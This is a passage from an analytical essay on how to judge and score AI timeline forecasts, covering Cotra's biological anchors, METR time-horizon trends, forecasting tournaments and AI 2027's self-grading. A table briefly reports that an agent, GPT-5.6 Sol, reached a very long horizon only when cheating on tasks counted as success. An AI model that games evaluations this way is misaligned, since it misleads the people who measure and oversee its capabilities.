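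The test is harder to run on someone else, because only the forecaster knows what they would have accepted. The best evidence is a case in which the same method produced a result the forecaster didn't want. Epoch AI kept WeirdML in its April study even though WeirdML was the only measure that showed no speed-up, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures in a way that narrowed the gap he was arguing for. Neither proves good faith, but a forecaster with no such case in a long record deserves more suspicion.

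### Fixing the choices in advance

A forecaster who commits to choices about method before seeing the data can't adjust them to suit the result. Epoch committed in this way to six months as its main test horizon. But what a forecaster already knows about the past can still influence those choices.

When the data already exist, analysts can instead hide the result from themselves until they have chosen their methods. Physicists sometimes do this by scrambling the labels in their data. A forecaster could choose the starting horizon, the trend and the threshold before calculating the date, though anyone who has worked with these charts for long can probably guess it.

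Committing to a method in advance also doesn't make the choice less arbitrary. Steegen et al. note that a preregistered study still shows the result of only one combination of choices, not how the others would have turned out. Mayo argues in *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) that stating a hypothesis in advance can itself drive researchers to construct data that support it, and a forecaster who announces "AI by 2030" likewise has a result to defend.

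### New predictions or new excuses

A forecaster's response to contrary evidence often reveals more than the original forecast. Popper thought a failed prediction should count against the theory. But scientists seldom drop a good theory at the first failure, and Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that they are often right to keep it.

Lakatos described a research programme as a hard core of central ideas surrounded by a protective belt of other assumptions. When a prediction fails, scientists change the belt and keep the core. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws implied. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet must be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune about one degree from that spot. Mercury was also straying from its predicted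 orbit, and Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

Both times Le Verrier was defending Newton's theory, but he did it by predicting something astronomers could look for. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if its changes only explain failures after they happen.

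Suppose AI solves a benchmark that a sceptic said it couldn't, and the sceptic answers that the solutions had leaked into the training data. That reply is reasonable because it implies that the same model will fail on fresh problems of equal difficulty. If the model solves those too, and the sceptic says they must have been easy without making a new prediction, the sceptic's programme has started to degenerate. Likewise, a forecaster of fast progress who blames a missed date on scarce computing power should say what will happen once the computing power is available.

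Lakatos's test has no deadline. A degenerating research programme can recover, and he thought it rational to stay with one as long as its supporters kept an honest public record of its failures. Paul Feyerabend objected that a rule that lets people wait indefinitely forbids nothing. A forecast's deadline partly solves this problem, because the original claim fails if it hasn't come true by then, even if the forecaster's wider view survives.

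### How biological anchors worked

All these tests can be tried on one well-documented forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a 169-page report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. She gave "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) goes through the calculation:

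1. The brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each firing about once a second, so it does very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.
2. Human designs may be less efficient than evolved ones. Cotra allowed for this with a factor of ten, which gives 10<sup>16</sup>.
3. If each parameter does about ten operations a second, the AI needs 10<sup>15</sup> parameters.
4. Training it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations if it can learn from quick feedback, 10<sup>33</sup> if the feedback takes longer, and 10<sup>36</sup> if it takes years.
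5. Three other anchors give different totals. One counts the brain's operations during a human childhood (10<sup>24</sup>), one uses the size of the human genome, and one counts the operations in all animal brains throughout evolution.
6. Cotra weighted the anchors, then projected the price of computing, companies' budgets and the efficiency of algorithms to find the year in which somebody could afford the training.

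Many of these inputs are judgements. Nobody had measured the efficiency penalty or how long an AI would need to wait for feedback, and Cotra chose the weights herself. Her interpretation of the result was also a judgement. According to Alexander, she saw reasons to treat it as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, and compromised by calling it a central estimate.

A simplified version shows how far each choice moves the date. GPT-3, the leading model in 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. If effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows by a factor of *g* each year, companies reach a requirement *R* in

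$$\text{year} = 2020 + \frac{\log\,(R / 10^{23})}{\log g}$$

The first column of dates below uses growth of 3.6 times a year, roughly what Cotra expected, and the second uses 10.7 times, roughly what happened.

| Requirement | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (one childhood) | 2022 | 2021 |
| 10<sup>30</sup> (quick feedback) | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10<sup>33</sup> (slower feedback) | 2038 | 2030 |
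| 10<sup>36</sup> (feedback after years) | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10<sup>45</sup> (all of evolution) | 2060 | 2041 |

Cotra's median was later than most of the dates in the first column because her model also assumed that spending growth would slow once training costs became large compared with the economy. With growth of 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error about the brain moves the date by less than two years, while the choice of anchor moves it by up to 38 years.

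### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of imaginary conversations, starting in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had used a comparison with the brain to predict strong AI by 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers use computing power so differently that we can infer little about how much a computer needs from how much a brain uses. If he is right, the date depends on the forecaster's adjustments, which can produce almost any answer.

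He also thought such estimates always put AI about 30 years away. *Bio Anchors* reproduces Alexander's paraphrase of the argument, which has him predicting that another such estimate will appear two years before the end of the world and be just as uninformative. Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it, which is uncomfortably close to his figure.

Her side replied, among other things, that the calculation gives a loose limit rather than a precise date, since companies could probably build the AI by brute force by then if they hadn't found a better way. In the same paraphrase, they also said the method would have given a date of about 2050 in earlier years too, so the date wasn't receding. This is a good answer to the 30-year complaint, but it relies on a hindcast by people who knew which answer they wanted to match.

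In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander adds that the strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. He concedes that this could be luck. This cancellation is a weak defence of the method, because a forecaster who weighted the extreme anchors differently would have got a different date with just as much justification. However, Cotra published her weights and gave readers a tool for changing them, which someone hiding a conclusion would be unlikely to do.

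### Which inputs proved wrong

The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, an input that hardly anyone was arguing about. Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's model, and of a later version by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasters were close on companies' spending and the price of computing, but they left out the growing length of training runs and expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. The error about algorithms accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

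Cotra had said that she had thought about this input least. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computing power needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, partly because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at transformative AI. She added that some readers would want to adjust the figure the other way.

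The simple formula can separate the effect of her judgement from that of her data. Halving every 16 months is an improvement of 68% a year. Using that figure instead of 30% moves the date for the 10<sup>33</sup> anchor from 2038 to 2035, and using all of Epoch's figures moves it to 2030. So her adjustment caused about three years of the eight-year error. Most of the rest came from a source that underestimated progress on leading models because it measured image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains.

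Two critics came close to spotting this in advance. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the complicated model depended on just one or two numbers. He meant mainly Moore's law, which turned out not to matter much, but he also noticed that the forecast for algorithms had very little support. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety lab Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and objected that she had used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. A multiverse analysis with three values for algorithmic progress would have shown the problem. It would probably also have given a higher probability to the early dates that many forecasters now expect, which her report put at 10% or less.

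One reader, in a comment headed *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, suspects that social pressure at Open Philanthropy to give a respectable answer pushed Cotra's date later, perhaps without her noticing, but concedes that this is hard to falsify. Her errors did mostly point the same way, but with four independent inputs, all the errors would agree in direction one time in eight by chance. By 2022 she had also moved her median to 2040, which someone protecting a comfortable date would be unlikely to do.

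Alexander's retrospective should face the same tests. He is a co-author of AI 2027, so a corrected model that gives 2030 suits him, and he remarks that the date "matches the current vibes". It's fair to ask whether he would have called the method vindicated if the corrections had given 2070. He also accepts the corrected growth rates but leaves the anchors unchanged, although he thinks all three feedback times may have been wrong by a factor of ten or more. This is defensible because only the rates are backed by measurements, but the agreement with 2030 supports the anchors less than it seems to.

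Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was basically right to expect AI before 2050, either because existing methods would work sooner or because researchers would invent new ones. Alexander doesn't think any new approach has upset the trend, though other readers think reasoning models have. Yudkowsky's forecast may prove closer than Cotra's, but it is harder to score because he gave few numbers apart from a half-serious even-odds bet on 2030.

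### Incentives on every side

A company with a reason to exaggerate AI progress may still understate it. Companies raising money have a reason to say that AI is improving fast, and according to ETV Bharat, Anthropic was preparing in early November 2026 for what could be the largest share offering in history. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

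A cynic can explain that too, because a factor of 2 would have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. The basic trouble with arguing from motives is that they can fit opposite results. Anthropic had a reason to report a high number and a reason to report a low one, so we can't predict from its motives which it would report.

Safety groups have mixed motives too. An early date makes their work look more urgent to donors, and METR depends on donations as well as on companies for access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of AI safety, but the median date it published now looks about twenty years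 too late, whereas simple alarmism would have led to a date that was too early.

Critics have reputations to protect. Gary Marcus published an essay in March 2022 called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and he would be embarrassed to conclude now that there was no wall. Yudkowsky would be just as embarrassed to conclude that the danger from AI was distant. People with a long public record find it harder to change their minds, but others can check how often they were right.

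A more personal motive is the hope of living to see AI, and perhaps of being saved by it. Some writers use the name "Maes–Garreau law" for the claim that people predict such a technology will arrive just before they die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this claim in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) by comparing 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, from forecasts going back to 1950, with each forecaster's expected lifespan. The predicted dates didn't cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths, so the claim didn't hold in their data.

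Over a third of the predictions in the sample put AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were made, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience and late enough that few people will check, so this pattern might reflect a motive. But people who expect a single unpredictable breakthrough could honestly give such dates too. The sample also includes only people who published a date, which probably leaves out those who thought the question was unanswerable.

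### The evidence Anthropic removed

Readers can run most of these tests only if the choices and data are public. Anthropic's redactions, made while it was preparing to sell shares, prevent readers from running them on much of METR's best evidence, although METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, before METR had reached any conclusion about how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of that division.

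Pip White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, declined to give a British parliamentary committee METR's full report. In a letter to the committee on 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) repeated the company's two reasons: commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers.

These reasons could be both sincere and convenient. Details of how a company doubled its pace would help its competitors, and a company that fears a race has reason to withhold them whether or not it is selling shares. The reversal test helps little here, because the information would be commercially sensitive whether it made the acceleration look larger or smaller.

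The same-day reply from the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, offered a better test. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If Anthropic's only worry is that competitors will read the report, sharing it confidentially should remove most of that worry, and a second refusal would need a different reason, such as the risk of a leak.

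## Scoring forecasts after their dates have passed

Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone can check it against the outcome without seeing private evidence or guessing at motives. The scorer can still cheat by choosing which forecasts to count. As with hindcasts, a fair score covers every attempt and appears next to the score of a simple baseline. It also has to use the terms the author set when making the forecast.

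The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them all a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, a score of 57% if a partial success counts as half. A reader who saw only the 33 successes would overestimate the report's accuracy. As a rough baseline, if every prediction was that something new would happen, someone who answered "no" each time would have scored 43%.

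### METR's two growth rates after one year

METR's forecast of month-long tasks isn't due until the end of the decade, but anyone can already score the yearly predictions its growth rates imply. Starting from a one-hour horizon, a seven-month doubling time predicts 3.3 hours after twelve months, and a four-month doubling time predicts 8 hours. By then METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours that includes the four-month prediction but not the seven-month one. The seven-month prediction was 1.9 doublings too low and the four-month prediction was 0.6 too low, while a forecast of no change would have been 3.6 too low.

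An error in the starting value would shift both lines. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 56 minutes on the old task suite and 60 on the new one, so one hour is a reasonable starting value. But the interval on the new suite runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If the true figure was 106 minutes, the seven-month line would have reached 5.8 hours after a year, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

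That would take bad luck at both ends. The error is about 0.8 doublings at the start and 1.2 at the end, in the directions that would rescue the seven-month line. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + 1.2^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ doublings}$$

which is less than the 1.9 by which the line missed.

The choice of task suite matters more. The next table adds two earlier models and starts both lines from one hour on the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Figures are in hours, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets.

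| Model | Seven-month line | Four-month line | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 | 4.7 | 4.8 (1.8–21) | 5.3 (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 | 7.2 | – | 12 (5.3–66) |

On the new suite, the seven-month line is below all three intervals. On the old suite, which METR was using when it made the forecast, both lines are inside both intervals, so scoring strictly on the original terms at the end of 2025 would have produced a tie. METR calculated the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 before it corrected its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' figures by at most 20%, and a cut of that size would bring the seven-month line back inside the intervals for those two models.

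So the result for that first year depends mostly on Opus 4.6, the model METR could measure least well. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates its time horizon at 7 hours 11 minutes using only unpublished tasks, which is almost exactly on the four-month line. The lowest corrected estimate, 5 hours 20 minutes, is still closer to the four-month line than to the seven-month line. But it is less than one doubling above the seven-month line, which is too small a gap to rule that line out.

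Later measurements make the seven-month doubling line hard to defend. METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, when the line was still below four hours. By November, when Faisal reported tasks of about a work week, the seven-month line had reached about seven hours and the four-month line 32 hours. The measurements do not show whether growth was faster than one doubling every four months.

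Kwa and colleagues at METR expected one to four doublings a year, rather than exactly one every seven months. Going from one hour to 12 is 3.6 doublings, near the top of that range. The researchers also wrote that if the trend continued for two to four more years, agents would be capable of a wide range of week-long tasks. By Faisal's account, agents reached week-long tasks in about 20 months, although METR's tasks may not amount to "a wide range".

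### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes. On AI, the participants had given low probabilities to what happened:

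| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions. Both groups' figures were far below that, and the superforecasters, who had the better general record, did worse on AI.

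Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a forecast of no change or a simple extension of the trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend forecast either. On the AI questions, a forecast of no change would have done even worse than the participants, because scores rose more than the participants expected.

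The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. The most accurate participants disagreed about the long run, so there is no shared view for everyone else to adopt.

The same institute now surveys a different panel every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

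Nobody will be able to score those dates for a long time, but the survey also asked respondents to predict the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

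Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling every seven months. The experts had in effect extended METR's long-run trend, when the trend since 2023 was already much faster. Their forecast will probably be too low, though it could still be nearly right if METR publishes no higher 80% figure this year. Even at seven months per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert expected that only by 2030. Some experts may have expected progress to slow, which is a legitimate forecast, but the median superforecaster's answer of 2028 was much closer to the trend.

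### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

Forecasts from people who expect fast progress have also been checked against results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024. Half of them expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so if belief in short timelines inflates forecasts, their predictions for 2025 should tend to be too high.

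| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
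| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. It was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where it was barely more accurate than assuming no change. Models reached 88% on that benchmark the following April, so the forecast was about four months early.

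The forecasters did worse on effects outside the tests. They expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Better benchmark scores don't translate into revenue or public concern at a fixed rate, so a good record of forecasting one of these measures is little reason to trust a forecast of another.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she multiplied that figure by the growth she expected and got $17 billion. With a better starting figure of $6.4 billion, the same growth would have given about $24 billion, which was still too low but much closer. She still counts the result as a bad miss, and she is right to, because a scorer who corrects the inputs afterwards should report both the original and the corrected forecasts.

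### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In the same January post, Cotra gave medians for the end of 2026, most of them with ranges. She also listed five things AI probably would be able to do by then and five it probably wouldn't, with about 80% confidence in each. For example, she expected it to be able to organise a child's birthday party but not a wedding with 100 guests. Predicting both what AI will and won't be able to do makes it harder for a forecaster to score well just by leaning towards fast or slow progress.

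Two of her median forecasts concern the measures in this debate, and one may prove more accurate than the other. She forecast an ECI of 169, which equals the top score at the time plus a year's growth. The best public score was 162.5 in June and would reach about 170 after another six months at the pace of the first half of the year. She also forecast a METR 50% horizon of 24 hours, which she raised to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

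Her original forecast was for the longest horizon anyone had *reported* by 31 December, with a central range of 15 to about 40 hours. That word could decide the score:

| Reading of the 2026 result | Horizon | Forecast of 24 hours | Revision to over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | within range | not shown |
| Faisal's report on METR's November tasks | about 40 hours | at the top of the range | too high |
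| GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | far too low | correct |

Few people would accept the last row, since an agent that cheats hasn't done the task. On either of the other rows, the forecast she withdrew as too low did reasonably well. That doesn't make the revision unreasonable, because she was trying to predict what agents could really do, and METR's tasks may be too short to show it. The trouble came from a problem she had noted in January, when she said that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately and that she wasn't thinking too hard about how this would change the test.

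### How AI 2027 graded itself

AI Futures Project has scored its AI 2027 scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each result into a pace, where 1 means events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The individual results varied a lot:

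- **Software benchmark:** the scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. That is about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Competition:** the leading company was zero to two months ahead of its American rivals, where the scenario had three to nine.

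The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories first to keep that topic from dominating. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The team published all of these figures and chose a low one as its headline, which would be an unlikely choice for someone trying to protect the scenario.

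AI 2027 has two scores for time horizons because it published two curves. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of its timelines model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which the team had drawn incorrectly. A scorer should keep both scores, because the model better reflects what the forecasters believed but most readers saw the graph.

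The second grading, in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise may be real, but the team had also removed older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had done badly, and late-2025 computing power, which had done fairly well. Removing them was sensible, since a prediction for 2025 is little evidence of the pace in mid-2026, but it makes the two gradings hard to compare. The team also listed its new misses. China hadn't merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the biggest error was on public concern about AI, as measured by the survey the team had chosen.

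### Months ahead, or 100 times too optimistic

In November 2026, two commentators used real data on different measures to reach opposite conclusions about AI 2027. One, thezvi, wrote that AI research was accelerating "several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline". The other, Naam, found that the scenario had overestimated AI by more than 100 times.

| Verdict | What it rests on | What AI 2027 had committed to |
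|---|---|---|
| Months ahead | Models at Anthropic improving about twice as fast as before | AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 |
| Over 100 times too optimistic | Real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success | METR-style tasks at 80% success, about three work weeks long by the end of 2026 |

METR's twofold speed-up includes every cause, while the scenario's 1.9 counts only help from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which leaves a factor of 1.2 for other causes, so AI's contribution is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Adding the modest help researchers already had from AI in 2025 might bring it close to 1.8. That is roughly on schedule, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the whole speed-up is too wide to show whether Anthropic is a few months ahead of the scenario or behind it.

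Naam's comparison has a similar problem, in the other direction. Three work weeks is 120 hours, which is 450 times his figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, or nearly nine doublings. His own estimate of a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work accounts for five of those doublings. AI 2027 made no prediction about real tasks at 80% success, and Naam acknowledges that its forecasters had said the gap could be large.

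The other four doublings are a miss on the measure that AI 2027 did choose. Naam's conversion from the ECI puts the benchmark horizon of OpenAI's models at about nine hours in October. Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best models, using Anthropic's internal index. Neither figure is close to 120 hours, and two months is a short time to make up the difference. The pace of 1.04 in the first grading did not indicate this miss because it came from the early part of a curve that steepens sharply later.

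So whether AI 2027 is on track depends on which prediction is being checked. The scenario was about right on how much AI research would speed up, as thezvi says. The time horizons it predicted were too long, as Naam says, though by much less than 100 times on the scale it used.

### When the errors all point the same way

The results on all four of the tournament's AI questions were higher than participants expected. But language models improved at all the skills in these questions over the same period, so a single mistake may explain all four underestimates.

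The superforecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Neither a general distrust of new technology nor a general enthusiasm for it would explain both sets of errors, so they are weak evidence of a motive.

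A long run of errors in one direction is good evidence of bias, in the statistical sense that the next forecast will probably be wrong in the same direction. It doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a wish for a certain answer, a bad model or an old trend that the forecaster trusted for too long. The forecaster's response to the errors is more informative. Eli Lifland used to set his forecasts later than his model's dates, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. When the model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, he said 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to correct. He still adjusts this way, but by less, because the team has tested the new model more thoroughly.

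A forecaster with a motive would be more likely to drop the measures it predicted wrongly. The AI Futures Project could rule this out in its next grading by again scoring all 15 original numerical predictions, including the ones it removed, alongside any new set it prefers.
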